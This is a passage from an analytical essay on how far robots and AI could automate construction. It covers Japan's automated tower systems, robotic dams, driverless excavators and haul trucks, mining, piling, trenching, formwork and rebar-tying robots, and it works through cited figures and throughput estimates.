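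The firms then cut back on these systems. Obayashi compared the cost and time of several plans for the fifth use of ABCS, on a 22-storey office building, and decided to put the factory over only part of the building (Ikeda and Harada, 2006, *Application of the Automated Building Construction System Using the Conventional Construction Method*). By 2021 Potter could find no sign that anyone still used a complete system. Builders went on using some components separately, and the survey lists the Tokyo Skytree as a project that used parts of ABCS.

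A South Korean consortium tried to lower costs with a lighter, reusable factory, in a project that ran from 2006 to 2011 and cost about $20 million. In a seven-storey test building, crews erected the lower three floors in the usual way and used the new system for the upper four. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of Robot-based Automated Construction System*, Lee (2015) puts the new system's cost at about $216,000 a floor, about six times the $34,000 for the ordinary method. Lee also reports a 9.5% productivity gain in joining beams to columns, but the underlying rates, 7.06 beams an hour against 6.73, give a gain of only about 5%.

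Low volume explains most of the sixfold difference in cost. The consortium designed the system for towers of 40 storeys or more but had to spread the cost of the whole factory over only four floors. Spreading every cost except the steel over 40 floors would bring the total down to about $53,000 a floor, still more than one and a half times the ordinary cost. The special joints that the robot needed account for part of the remaining difference.

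Lee blames the end of the Japanese systems on high investment costs, a lack of government money and factories too massive to take apart safely and reuse. The last point is too strong, since Shimizu reused almost all of its Nagoya equipment at Yokohama, and Obayashi cut down and adapted its first Big Canopy roof for the next project.

### A dam, and the industry in 2026

A concrete dam ought to suit robots better than an office tower, because it consists of large, simple blocks poured one after another. Obayashi tried building one with robots in Mie Prefecture, 84 metres high and 334 metres long. Global Construction Review's *Contractor builds dam in Japan with robots* describes remotely controlled cranes that poured the concrete, and robots that treated each slab's surface and raised the formwork. People still monitored and guided some of the machines. At the time of the report, before the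 planned completion in March 2023, productivity had risen only about 10%. The head of Obayashi's dam unit thought the method might eventually cut building time by 30%.

The people selling and buying these machines remain cautious. Obayashi and JTC, a Singapore government agency, list the remaining obstacles as the cost of introducing and running robots, fitting them to sites, training operators, and missing standards and regulations. *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments* (Athow and Hale, 2026) takes its headline from a comment about autonomous machines. Foundamental expects builders to buy humanoid robots in large numbers only after the robots reach at least 70% uptime and are approved on safety and insurance.

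Investors have become more hopeful about construction robots. Small machines for repetitive jobs have had the most success so far, but Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that this is starting to change. In August 2026 the investment group SoftBank backed a $200 million funding round for Gravis Robotics. Funding on that scale shows that investors expect a market, but it is not yet evidence of cheaper buildings.

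### What a capable controller would fix

Optimists reply that the robots of the 1980s and 1990s could barely perceive or plan. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, Binder argues that AGI would remove much of what made robots impractical. That passage is mainly about factory robots, but the argument can be tested against each of the building-site failures.

AI would most clearly help with programming. Preparing an industrial arm for a new task costs several times as much as the arm, and Binder expects most of this cost to disappear once AI can work out the process and adjust it along the way. The Japanese builders also had to design each building around the robots, and AI could do much of that design work. But Shimizu's cranes and welding robots already ran well on the computers of the time, so most of the benefit of AI would have to come from jobs that the contractors never automated.

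Exceptions stopped the early robots because the robots couldn't tell that something had gone wrong. Binder replies that a process can fail once in a thousand times if the AI notices and directs the machines to deal with it. Big Canopy lifted about 740 items per floor, so at that rate it would have had about three failed deliveries every four floors, which is manageable. Even if better software recognises an exception, the robot may need a particular tool to fix it. When bolt holes don't quite line up, an ironworker widens them with a reamer. The Korean robot had no way to do this, so the steel had to arrive with holes aligned to within 1.5 millimetres instead of 2.

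Coordination improved a lot even without modern AI. At Yokohama, Shimizu cut the time per floor from 7 days to 5.5, mainly by moving materials more efficiently. It had added control computers and changed the rules for assigning hoists, while workers got better with practice and early equipment faults disappeared. At Nagoya, the time per floor fell from 9 days to 5. AI that carried its experience from one site to the next could start near the faster pace, without the need to retrain half the crew. It could also take over the monitoring that held back the dam trial, though Global Construction Review does not report how much labour that monitoring used.

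### What it would leave

Set-up was partly a control problem as well as a physical one. The contractors built factories on top of towers because their robots could not cope with an ordinary site. Binder imagines machines that could, such as a small demolition robot with arms and interchangeable tools, or a boom lift with arms in place of the basket. They would drive to the work, as excavators do now, and need no 1,200-ton platform. If such machines work, they would eliminate the largest fixed cost of the Japanese systems. But the platform also carried cranes and kept out the rain, and many sites would still need something to do both. Experience also reduces set-up work. Shimizu's specialists needed about half as many hours to assemble, adjust and maintain the equipment at Yokohama as at Nagoya, after allowing for Yokohama's larger size.

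Transport depends more on machinery than on intelligence. Furuya and colleagues express the time between deliveries in the original Big Canopy as:

*time between deliveries = the longest of (lift cycle, delivery crane cycle, half the erection crane cycle)*

Two cranes share the erection step, so its cycle time counts as half. If the lift takes eight minutes, the delivery crane five and each erection crane twelve, the lift is the slowest step. A load then arrives every eight minutes, and a faster erection crane doesn't change that. The lift also takes longer as the building rises. Proponents can reply that many factories are low, which shortens the lifts, but heavy parts still have to cross the site, and crews still have to haul the machines from one project to the next.

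Robots sit idle because of poor scheduling or because there is no work left for them to do, and AI would help only with the first. Shimizu's full system had up to 24 robotic trolleys, but some projects ran with only ten active. Better scheduling might have used more of them, but it could not create work for a welding robot after the last joint. Binder's general machines would change tools and move on to another task, and could work through the night. This is a reasonable reply, but a machine that does many jobs usually does each one more slowly than a specialised machine, and it can use the extra hours only if it doesn't break down.

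Low production volume is the hardest cause to remove. In Binder's fast-growing economy, demand for construction would be high enough for robot makers to produce in bulk, but only after robots had become cheap enough to build most things. Until then, the early models would have to make money on today's projects or rely on investors willing to wait. Using the same machines on many kinds of project could also raise volume, whereas each Japanese system suited a narrow range of towers. Fast redesign by AI would help, as Binder suggests, but engineers would still have to wait for machines to wear out in mud and rain before they knew what to change.

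## Moving earth without operators

Earthmoving avoids several of the problems that defeated Japan's automated building systems. An excavator arrives ready to work, and contractors use similar models on almost every project, so control kits for them have a large market. Finished ground usually has to match the drawings only to within a few centimetres, which is much less precise than the Korean bolting robot had to be.

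### How a driverless excavator works

The control system first has to locate the machine. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by metres, so contractors place a second receiver at a surveyed point and use it to correct the readings on the machine. *A Material Transport System Using Automated Dump Trucks at a CSG Dam* (Ishikawa, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method gives the position of driverless trucks belonging to the Japanese contractor Kajima to within 2 centimetres and their heading to within 0.3 degrees. On an excavator, a heading error of 0.3 degrees would misplace a bucket ten metres away by about 5 centimetres. Sensors at the joints of the boom, arm and bucket measure their angles, which are used to calculate the position of the bucket's teeth.

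The system also needs the shape of the ground. Lidar scanners send out laser pulses and time their return, and software turns the distances into a terrain map, a grid with a height for every cell. The engineer's design surface is a second grid, so the work left in each cell is a subtraction:

*depth to cut = present height − design height*

A negative result means the cell needs filling. If a cell 20 centimetres square stands half a metre too high, it holds 0.02 cubic metres of soil to remove. Adding up the cells gives the volume left to dig. Every scoop changes the ground, so the scanners have to keep updating the map.

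Software then chooses the next dig from the places the bucket can reach. It favours spots that will fill the bucket and need only a short swing to the truck. It rules out any that would dig below the planned surface or undermine the ground beneath the tracks. It also has to plan where the machine stands, because an excavator that digs in the wrong order can cut off its own way out.

The stroke is harder to control. Hydraulic cylinders respond with a delay, and several moving at once compete for oil from the same pumps. The soil is also unpredictable, so a stroke that fills the bucket in loose sand may stall in clay or hit a boulder. A good operator notices the engine straining and eases the bucket upwards, but an automatic controller has to make that correction using joint speeds and hydraulic pressures.

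Scanners and cameras also detect people. Kajima's machines stop for a person or an obstacle and restart once the path is clear, according to *A4CSEL*, a web page by the Kajima, Maeda and Takenaka Civil Engineering joint venture. Contractors can add a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps the machine in an area closed to workers. On a busy site, the machine still needs detection because a water truck may drive up to it.

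Finally, the software checks whether the machine is making progress and calls a remote supervisor if the machine gets stuck. The number of calls largely determines how much labour the system saves. A supervisor could look after at most 20 machines if each needed three minutes of attention an hour, and at most six if each needed ten.

### Learning to dig

Engineers used to write explicit rules for digging. Bedrock Robotics, the start-up whose excavators work at Sundt's factory site, instead trains a model on recordings of human operators. In *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* (Oitzman, 2025), chief executive Boris Sofman compares the model to a language model that outputs a machine's path rather than words. Sundt's project manager told ENR that several experienced operators taught the system, because each digs differently. A model trained this way can pick up tacit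 knowledge, as Binder expects, but it may perform badly in situations the recordings don't include.

The other main approach is reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. Pascal Egli and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich used it in 2022 to train a controller on simulated soils whose properties varied at random. The controller had to fill the bucket without stalling the machine or lifting it off the ground. It received only joint angles, speeds and pressures, so it had to infer the soil's properties from the machine's response. The researchers then ran it on a real 12-tonne excavator, where it adapted to different soils.

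But filling a bucket is only part of earthmoving. Keiji Nagatani (2025), a roboticist at the University of Tsukuba, repeats a contractor's complaint that automated machines can make the movements but can't do the job. In many demonstrations, Nagatani writes, engineers decide beforehand where and how the machine will move, and it moves slowly, like a poor operator. Nagatani estimates that planning and giving instructions make up 80% of earthwork. A foreman adapts the plan to the site and gives loose instructions, and the operators work out what the foreman wants. Nagatani concluded in March 2025 that full automation was still a long way off.

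This is a serious limit on present systems, but mostly one of judgement. A foreman with good cameras and survey data could do much of the planning from an office, so AGI as defined here could do it too. The physical part of digging looks closer to solved, at least for bulk work.

### What one excavator can move

An excavator's hourly output depends on four things:

*output per hour = bucket size × fill × (3,600 ÷ cycle time in seconds) × availability*

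Fill is the share of the bucket that an average scoop occupies. The cycle is one round of digging, swinging, tipping and returning. Availability is the share of scheduled time when the machine can work.

A machine with a 2.5-cubic-metre bucket, 90% full on average, and a 20-second cycle makes 180 cycles an hour. It moves 405 cubic metres of loose soil in that time, or about 344 at 85% availability. The table compares a 12-hour day, the schedule at Sundt's factory site, with round-the-clock running. The figures are illustrative.

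| Case | Cycle time | Availability | Hours a day | Cubic metres a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, one long shift | 20 s | 85% | 12 | 4,100 |
| Driverless, same speed | 20 s | 85% | 24 | 8,300 |
| Driverless, longer cycle | 25 s | 85% | 24 | 6,600 |
| Driverless, longer cycle and more downtime | 25 s | 70% | 24 | 5,400 |

Even the last machine does about a third more work in a day than the operator. With equal availability, a driverless excavator could take 40 seconds per cycle and still match the operator's output over a 12-hour shift. Slow movement is therefore less of a handicap than Nagatani's criticism might suggest, provided the site can stay open at night.

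Contractors can already run day and night by hiring a second crew. A driverless excavator makes this cheaper and easier to staff, especially at remote sites. But crews often service machines overnight, so a machine that runs around the clock loses working time to refueling, greasing and repairs.

Automating the trucks saves more labour than automating the excavator. In this example, nine scoops fill a 20-cubic-metre truck in three minutes. If each truck takes 15 minutes to load, haul, tip and return, it takes five trucks to keep the excavator busy. Automating only the excavator saves one job out of six, and working through the night still requires five drivers.

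### Bedrock's empty cabs

Bedrock's first large job used this arrangement. By November 2025 its excavators had moved 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) from a prepared pile at Sundt's site, under human supervision. At the rate in the example above, one excavator would move that much in about 145 hours, or twelve of Sundt's 12-hour days. The job showed that the system could do productive work on a live site, but the amount of earth was small by the standards of heavy construction.

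Bedrock removed the operators in August 2026. Obando (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that "on a number of construction sites, the excavator cab is now empty". BD+C's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* lists three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthworks site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a job of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. Those volumes are for the whole projects, and Bedrock's share of them may be small.

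Bedrock's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, says the company's current work is clearing earth, cutting and filling, and rough digging ahead of foundations. In *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), Peterson says the company is only starting on jobs that need more finesse. Teams of excavators, bulldozers, graders and trucks that coordinate their own work are also still to come. A site manager sets the initial plan. Trenching around buried utilities is harder still, since a small mistake can cut a live cable or a gas main.

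The empty cabs are a large, observable change within two years of Bedrock's first test on a real site. The company's other claims are harder to assess. It advertises a kit that can be fitted to existing machines in a day, but in August it was deploying only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected the company to be running on contractors' own equipment by the end of the year. Oitzman gives no figures for output per hour or for how often the machines need human help, so it is impossible to say how much labour each empty cab saves.

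Gravis Robotics, which SoftBank backs, grew out of the ETH Zurich research and also fits sensors and software to existing excavators. Develon, a South Korean equipment maker, demonstrated driverless excavators and loaders in 2019 under the name Concept-X, when the company was still part of the Doosan group. An established manufacturer can build electronic controls into its machines at the factory, so contractors don't have to convert them later. But demonstrations are weaker evidence than months of paid work, and the best-documented example of such work comes from a dam.

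### The control room for Naruse Dam

Kajima has used its automated construction system, A4CSEL, at Naruse Dam in northern Japan since 2020. The dam is 755 metres long and 114.5 metres high. Most of it is cemented sand and gravel, a low-cement mixture that machines spread in layers and compact with rollers, much as they would for an earth embankment. The job suits automation because the working surface is wide and flat, and the machines repeat the same operations for years.

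Kajima first divided the work into supplying, hauling, spreading and rolling material. Izushi and Hamamoto (2024), in *DX Solutions with the Automated Construction System A4CSEL*, explain that the engineers then broke these operations into individual movements and combined the movements into efficient cycles that the machines could repeat. Each cycle became a job like one on a factory production schedule.

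A genetic algorithm schedules the jobs. It starts with many possible schedules, scores each on measures such as time, cost and safety, combines the better ones into a new set, and repeats this until it has a good plan. Planning a 12-hour shift with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks takes about ten minutes. A control system then sends out the jobs and compares progress with the plan. Because automated machines take about the same time for each cycle, the plan stays useful for longer than it would with human operators.

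The machines are ordinary models that Kajima has converted. Engineers fixed a steering device to the existing wheel on the rollers, while the bulldozers take commands through an interface with their own controllers, according to International Water Power's *How automated dam construction tackles Japan's workforce shortage* (2026). The driverless trucks, which came last, reverse for up to 600 metres from where they are loaded to where they tip. This saves turning round but would be very difficult for a human driver. Software predicts where each truck will be and slows or stops it if another is in the way. Where routes cross, the software lets one truck through at a time.

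The loading equipment created a problem because it blocked the trucks' view of the satellites. Position errors rose from 2 centimetres to between 30 centimetres and 3 metres. For this short stretch, the software estimates the truck's movement from its speed *v* and its rate of turn *ω*. After each small time step *Δt*, it updates the position (*x*, *y*) and heading *θ*:

*new x = x + v cos θ Δt*
*new y = y + v sin θ Δt*
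*new θ = θ + ω Δt*

Small errors build up with every step, so Kajima allows this only on straight runs close to the loading point. In a test at the worst of the three loading points, the truck strayed about 16 centimetres sideways and stopped about 80 centimetres short, within the one-metre limit. In regular work the trucks were off their routes by about 10 centimetres on average, and none collided.

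From 2023, three controllers working in shifts in a room in Odawara ran 14 bulldozers, rollers and trucks day and night at a dam hundreds of kilometres away. The job had needed the same number of controllers on site, so moving them to Odawara spared people from living at the dam but didn't reduce the crew further. The machines covered up to 98% of a layer's area automatically. At the edges, where the shape varied, a person in Odawara shaped the slope with a teleoperated excavator. AGI could presumably take over that job, so placing the fill doesn't seem to require a human operator on the dam.

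The project placed 281,000 cubic metres in May 2023, a Japanese monthly record, but driverless trucks probably contributed little to it. Human drivers did all the hauling until early 2023, and the automated trucks ran for 3.5 months in total. On their busiest day, the automated trucks hauled 47 loads in about four hours, according to Ishikawa and colleagues. If each load was about 25 cubic metres, that is roughly 1,200 cubic metres, compared with a daily average of about 9,000 in the record month. The project showed that the whole sequence could run without drivers, but not that it could run at full speed for a season.

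Kajima's labour savings seem to come partly from a conveyor, which is an old technology. In its entry for the Japan Construction Machinery Award (2026), the company reports that one person replaced 11, but the comparison is with trucks driving all the way to the mixing plant. At Naruse, a conveyor about 800 metres long covered much of that distance. Ishikawa and colleagues compare the work with earlier work at the same dam and put the saving at up to six people, since one controller replaced seven drivers. The conveyor would then account for the other four or so.

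Most people at the dam were doing other work. The table tracks the project using the joint venture's newsletters from June 2023, December 2024 and June 2026.

| Newsletter | Sand-and-gravel fill placed | Concrete placed | People on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 55% | 54% | 595 |
| December 2024 | 100% | 91% | 376 |
| June 2026 | 100% | 99.9% | 175 |

Just after the record month, nearly 600 people worked on the contract, but only a few were controlling machines. The rest included office staff and crews building drainage tunnels and concrete structures. Machines placed the last of the fill in November 2024. The dam had reached its full height by June 2026, but 175 people were still working there, some of them on a bridge and a building over the lift shaft. The contract's end date has moved from December 2026 to March 2028. This change is weak evidence about the automated work,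 because the newsletter gives no reason for it and the automated work had finished long before.

Winter also halted round-the-clock placing for five months of the year. Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto (2025), in *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam*, report that snow restricted placing to the period from mid-April to mid-November.

### From the dam to ordinary sites

Automation is less advanced on factory sites, which have slopes, temporary roads and other contractors. At a land-development project north of Sendai, Kajima used one automated bulldozer and one automated roller. One person controlled both machines and directed four trucks with human drivers. That person came from the earthmoving contractor rather than Kajima's development team, which suggests that the system no longer needs its developers to run it. Another contractor, Japan Land Development, also kept drivers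 in the trucks when it tested A4CSEL at two similar sites, as it reports in *Trial Construction on Live Sites with the Automated Construction System A4CSEL* (2025).

Hauling is harder on these sites because the route changes as the ground does. Ishikawa and colleagues name sloping and winding roads as the next problem for their trucks. *Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat et al., 2025), a paper from Komatsu and its affiliate EARTHBRAIN, describes a self-driving carrier on crawler tracks as an initial step towards a fully unmanned site. The contractor Taisei tried to make route changes easier by letting site staff assemble a truck's tasks from blocks on a screen. In 2024 two of its driverless trucks and one teleoperated excavator moved about 47,000 tonnes of rock at the Naruse quarry in two months, without an accident. Two people ran the three machines, which saved one operator, and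 the saving would grow if they could look after more trucks.

Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, counted nine automated projects in the year to March 2026, up from four the year before. Teleoperated projects rose from 21 to 41, according to *Results of the Second Year of i-Construction 2.0* (MLIT, 2026). Automation is no longer limited to dams, and MLIT's slides, *Remote and Automated Construction at the Ministry*, mention that regional contractors have begun to use the technology. The ministry's plans remain cautious. Its draft *Roadmap for ICT and Remote Construction* has automated work becoming standard for some large earthworks in about six to ten years, and reaching large sites generally in 11 to 15.

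AGI could shorten that timetable, but it wouldn't remove every cause of delay. Izushi and Hamamoto want manufacturers to sell machines that accept outside commands, because converting each one takes time and money. The work also needs reliable data networks, which are hard to justify on small, short jobs, and rules on who is responsible after an accident. A very large industrial programme could pay for the machines and networks more easily than today's scattered projects can, but the rules depend on governments.

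### Open pits and underground mines

Mining companies have used driverless trucks to haul material in open pits since 2008, and thousands now operate worldwide. Each truck drives to the shovel, carries its load to the crusher or waste dump, tips it and returns. A central system assigns the routes and controls the junctions. People usually still operate the shovel, and maintenance crews refuel the trucks, change tyres and make repairs.

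A pit suits these trucks because the owner can keep out the public and fit a transmitter to every vehicle. The main haul roads stay in place for months or years, so a detailed map and a radio network pay for themselves. The trucks also save a lot of labour, because a truck that runs all week would otherwise need at least four drivers working 42 hours each. In its entry for the same award, Taisei contrasts these fixed routes with ordinary earthworks, where frequent changes have required specialist programmers.

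The trucks can help open a mine as well as run it, but they are less useful in the first months, when crews are still clearing land and building haul roads and the network isn't ready.

At some underground mines, loaders drive themselves between the broken rock and the dump point, but a remote operator fills the bucket. Extending the tunnels is less automated. Computer-controlled rigs can drill the blast holes in a planned pattern, but people often still load the explosives and install the roof support, close to rock that may fall.

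Road tunnels in Japan show how machines could take over some of that work. The contractor Maeda has a machine that lifts steel arches into place at the tunnel face and joins them without anyone going near the rock. According to the award applications, it needs one operator instead of five and takes 30–50% less time. To make this possible, Maeda redesigned the arch with a joint that snaps together and steel mesh fitted in advance. In the same applications, Kajima reports cutting the crew for a tunnel's concrete lining from seven to three, and Toda from six to four. Mines more often use rock bolts and sprayed concrete than steel arches, so they could use only part of this equipment.

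Shaft sinking is further from being done without operators. Crews usually drill and blast here too, but at the bottom of a narrow hole, beneath a hanging work platform. At the Jansen potash mine in Canada, contractors used large boring machines to cut two shafts about a kilometre deep without blasting. Crews still had to follow each machine down to line the shaft and extend its pipes and cables.

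## Foundations and the structural shell

A foundation or building frame consists of thousands of separate parts, each with its own position, and some must fit to within a millimetre or two. Earthmoving requires less precision, because an excavator can dump soil anywhere in a fill and a few centimetres of error in the finished surface rarely matters. Machines already supply most of the force in foundation and frame work, while people do the guiding and joining. Binder judged these tasks as a group, but some are much closer than others to running without people.

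### Piles

On soft ground, a rig hammers or vibrates long piles into the soil, or drills holes that crews fill with steel and concrete. One operator runs the rig, often using satellite guidance to find the right spot. Other workers hook up each pile, steady it as the rig pulls it upright, weld on extra lengths and trim the tops. These jobs are short and varied, so a single-purpose robot would suit them badly.

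Solar farms are easier because their piles are light steel posts in long rows. Built Robotics sells a converted excavator that drives the posts by itself, while an attendant keeps it supplied with piles, according to Equipment Journal's *Built Robotics develops the 1st fully autonomous solar piling system*. The contractor Blattner has agreed to use dozens of the company's robots over three years, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). But Built Robotics' *Technical Specifications* (2026) lists limits of 20 feet and 1,000 pounds per pile, and a 60-foot steel pile for a large building can weigh more than 5,000 pounds. Full-size rigs are strong enough for these piles, so AGI could probably drive them with existing equipment, though it would need other machines for the welding and trimming.

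Industrial builders can often avoid piles by choosing firm ground. On moderately weak soil, machines can compact the ground or mix cement into it so that shallow footings are enough. Very heavy equipment on deep, soft clay usually still needs piles.

### Trenches and buried services

Driverless excavators already dig trenches on some sites. *Construction Jobs Accelerate With Autonomous Robot Use* (Liebeskind, 2021) reports that Built's system dug 1,000 feet of trench for the engineering contractor Black & Veatch at a Florida solar farm. Another contractor, Mortenson, used it to dig foundation pits for wind turbines in Colorado while Built's staff watched. Black & Veatch later used it for 5,000-foot trenches and then for a whole project, according to Cadalyst's *Robots are coming to a construction site near you*.

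Black & Veatch liked trenching as a first use partly because it happens away from critical work, so few other crews have to wait if the machine stops. On a crowded factory site, a stoppage would delay more crews, and the ground may contain old pipes and cables. Built Robotics' *Oil & Gas Fuel Your Growth* recommends the company's trenching system for new sites or ones with mapped utilities, in soil up to a class called C-60, which rules out waterlogged ground. Better AI could extract more information from old drawings and radar scans. Where those are unreliable, crews uncover cables with hand tools or suction excavators, and a robot would have to do the same.

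Laying pipe is dangerous for the people in the trench. Equipment World's *12 Trench Collapse Deaths in 2025 So Far* (2025) reports 13 US deaths from trench collapses in 2024 and at least 12 more by early August 2025.

A fusion machine does part of the work of joining polyethylene pipe. McElroy's *Operator's Manual* (2011) sets out the steps for pipes up to 36 inches across. The machine clamps two pipe ends, shaves them flat and presses them against a hot plate. It then removes the plate, pushes the melted ends together and holds them until they cool. The finished joint is as strong as the pipe. In automatic mode, the machine controls the heating, pressing and cooling and records each joint. The operator loads the pipe, clears away shavings, checks the alignment, cleans the heater and inspects the result. Most of these tasks look possible for a robot arm with good cameras.

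Fusion also lets crews join long lengths of pipe at the surface and lower them into the trench, so fewer people have to go in. Crews still have to make branches and final connections at the bottom. To do this, they detach the clamping unit from its vehicle and lower it in by crane. Polyethylene weakens as it warms, so plants generally need steel for hot or high-pressure lines.

Some pipes don't need a trench. *Preventing Trenching Fatalities*, from the US public health agency CDC, recommends alternatives such as directional boring and pipe ramming. In directional boring, a steerable drill makes a tunnel and pulls the pipe back through it. In pipe ramming, a hammer drives a steel pipe through the soil. Both methods still require some digging at the ends. Boulders can deflect the drill, and it can't easily hold a slope steady enough for drains that rely on gravity. In open ground, a plough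 can cut a slot and lay cable in one pass, but electricians still have to join the ends.

### Formwork

Wet concrete pushes outwards on its mould almost like a liquid. At the bottom of a pour of height *h*, the pressure is at most:

*pressure = density × gravity × h*

Three metres of wet concrete can press on the bottom of its formwork with a force of about seven tonnes per square metre. Carpenters have to line up the panels, tie opposite sides together, brace them and seal the gaps, because a weak joint can burst. They also fix anchor bolts and the forms for openings in place before the pour. Cranes move large reusable panels, and hydraulic jacks can raise the forms for a tall core or silo as one unit.

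Repetition makes formwork easier to automate. Robots raised the forms on Obayashi's dam in Mie Prefecture, where similar blocks were poured one after another for years. The machine foundations in a process plant come in many shapes, so a robot would have to assemble a different form each time.

Simple factories don't need much formwork. A floor on the ground needs forms only around its edges and at joints, and crews can sometimes pour footings directly against firm soil. Concrete printing needs no formwork for walls because a computer-controlled nozzle lays them down in layers. Builders have printed houses and other low buildings, but a printed wall that must resist bending still needs steel across its layers, which people usually add by hand. Sometimes the printed part serves only as a mould for ordinary reinforced concrete.

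Specification Online's *HS2 harnessing the power of pioneering 3D concrete printing* (2021) describes a more ambitious plan, to print reinforced concrete on site for a British high-speed railway instead of using slabs delivered by road. The article is an announcement, so it doesn't show that the method worked. Building codes have fewer settled rules for printed structures than for ordinary concrete, and designers often need approval for each project.

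### Reinforcing steel

Concrete resists crushing but cracks easily when stretched, so builders embed steel bars where they expect tension. Ironworkers carry in the bars, space them and wire them together where they cross. The wire only has to hold the bars still until the concrete sets. Tying is simple, repetitive and hard on the back.

The most widely used robot for tying reinforcing bars is TyBot, from the Pennsylvania company Advanced Construction Robotics. It is a gantry that spans a bridge deck and ties the bars beneath it. PennDOT, the state's transport department, says it runs on the same rails as the machine that places the concrete, so crews don't have to build a separate track. Construction Dive reports that it makes more than 1,100 ties an hour, compared with 150 to 250 for a person. On a Wisconsin bridge it made 17,823 ties in two shifts, which would take one person about 90 hours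 at 200 ties an hour.

By 2024 TyBot had worked on more than 65 US projects, according to its maker's figures in Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* (2024). The Texas transport department's *Next gen innovation* describes a worker controlling the robot with a joystick, so it may not always run by itself.

The best comparison with hand tying comes from the Koppel Bridge in Pennsylvania in 2019. The contractor, Brayman, had its crew install the bars on two of the four spans, then brought in the robot to do most of the tying on the others. IronPros' *Rebar-Tying Robot Cuts Labor Hours and Work Duration on PA Bridge Replacement* reports that the robot cut both labour hours and work duration by 34%. Brayman had expected to save 20% of the hours. IronPros credits the rest to better planning and to the crew working faster so that the robot wouldn't catch up. The crew had already practised on two spans,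 which may explain part of the gain. Brayman's chief executive also co-founded the company that makes the robot.

The B1M's *Autonomous TyBot used on site* reports that TyBot takes half a shift to assemble and suits long, rectangular decks. On one deck it averaged 5.5 seconds per rebar tie, or about 650 ties an hour. Factory floors are also flat and often rectangular, but the contractor might have to add rails, and columns or equipment pits could block the gantry.

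Smaller robots could avoid the rails by crawling over the bars. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Perception and Equivariant Diffusion for Robust Multi-Node Rebar Tying* that an earlier crawler tended to push loose bars out of place. They used a robot arm instead, with software that finds the crossings in a 3D scan, puts them in order and plans how to tie each one. The planner needed only five to ten demonstrations, and the method covers upright and multi-layer bars. They built their test data from simulations, so it isn't yet clear how well the arm would work on a muddy foundation.

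Placing the bars is harder to automate than tying them, because the robot must lift and carry long, heavy steel. Advanced Construction Robotics makes a second machine, IronBOT, for this. Concrete Products (2024) reports that it was used for 164 tons of bar on a bridge deck in Orlando and reached a peak of 15 tons a day. At that rate, 164 tons would take about 11 days.

Contractors can also assemble the bars into cages elsewhere and lift them in by crane. A fixed robot can reach a cage from several sides and doesn't have to move over mud or loose bars. *Skanska rewrites the rules of rebar tying*, published by ABB, which supplied the robots, reports that trials cut the time to make a cage from 16 hours a tonne to one hour.

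The share of reinforcing steel that suits automated assembly depends on the design. Pratt (2022), in *Exploitation of Automation for Large-Scale Rebar Prefabrication*, estimated that existing equipment could assemble 20% of the more than 200,000 tonnes of modelled reinforcement at Britain's Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. New processes might raise the share to 46%. If the suitable steel took one hour of labour a tonne and the rest took 16, automation would save about 19% of assembly labour now and 43% with the new processes. These percentages exclude the work of lifting cages into place and connecting them to one another.

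Designers can make a larger share of cages suitable by making them more alike. CCS Best Practice's *Rebar Cages Onsite Prefabrication Jig* describes how the contractor Ferrovial Agroman standardised more than 1,200 cages for one roof slab so that workers could build them on a common template. Precision-made parts can also improve accuracy. In a demonstration at Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre, a cage built from such parts matched its design at least ten times as closely as a traditional one.

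For floors on the ground, the simplest solution is often to leave out most of the reinforcing bars. Builders can instead mix short steel fibres into the concrete to limit cracking in every direction, as they do in many warehouse floors. Fibres are much less effective than well-placed bars in heavily loaded beams and columns, and US codes allow them to replace bars in structural members only in limited cases. Floors that span between supports usually keep some bars even when fibres provide much of the reinforcement. For those floors, factories can weld parallel bars to thin steel strips and deliver them as rolls, which crews unroll on site.

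### Pouring and finishing the floor

A truck delivers the concrete and a pump with a folding boom carries it across the site. The pump operator steers the boom by radio while another worker guides the end of the hose. Others push a vibrating rod into the concrete to release trapped air. AGI could steer the boom, but a machine would also have to guide the hose. Self-compacting concrete flows into place without vibration, though it costs more and can press harder on the forms.

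Levelling a concrete floor is largely mechanised. A rotating laser marks out a flat plane above the floor. As the screed draws its blade across the wet concrete, sensors compare the blade's height with the plane and hydraulic cylinders adjust the blade. The operator positions the machine, and workers with rakes keep the concrete ahead of it at about the right height. Finishers smooth the surface later, and have to judge when to start, because they damage the surface if they start too early and the concrete becomes too hard to work if they wait too long.

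Japanese contractors had robots for finishing concrete by the 1990s. In the early 2020s Bright Dream Robotics, part of the Chinese property developer Country Garden, introduced levelling and trowelling robots on apartment sites. A large, open factory floor should suit these robots better than a building with many small rooms. People would probably still finish the edges and corners at first, because the robots need space to turn.

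Robots have also started drilling anchor holes in finished floors. SiliconANGLE's *August Robotics lands $30M to automate precision construction with robots* (2026) describes machines that take coordinates from the plans, drive across the slab and drill the holes. August Robotics has deployed them at large data-centre sites in the United States and Europe, but the article gives no output figures.

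Besides a hole, fixing a part to concrete requires holding the part in place while fastening it. *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (Yasutomi, Hatano and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot that holds and fastens the part. Drilling pushes back on the robot, which would normally require large, heavy arms. The robot's tools reduce that force, so its arms can be smaller, and people can carry it into a narrow space in sections. In experiments, it fixed a part automatically.

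### Lifting and joining the frame

Much of the work on a steel frame happens before the steel reaches the site. In a system from Kobelco, a Japanese steel and machinery maker, robots follow the design files to assemble and weld fittings onto beams. A person still loads the beam and the parts. That loading is easier to automate in a shop than on a building site, because the shop's racks and machines stay in the same place.

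On site, the crane does the lifting but has little control over how the load swings. A beam on a cable of length *L* behaves roughly like a pendulum, and one full swing takes:

*swing time = 2π × √(L ÷ gravity)*

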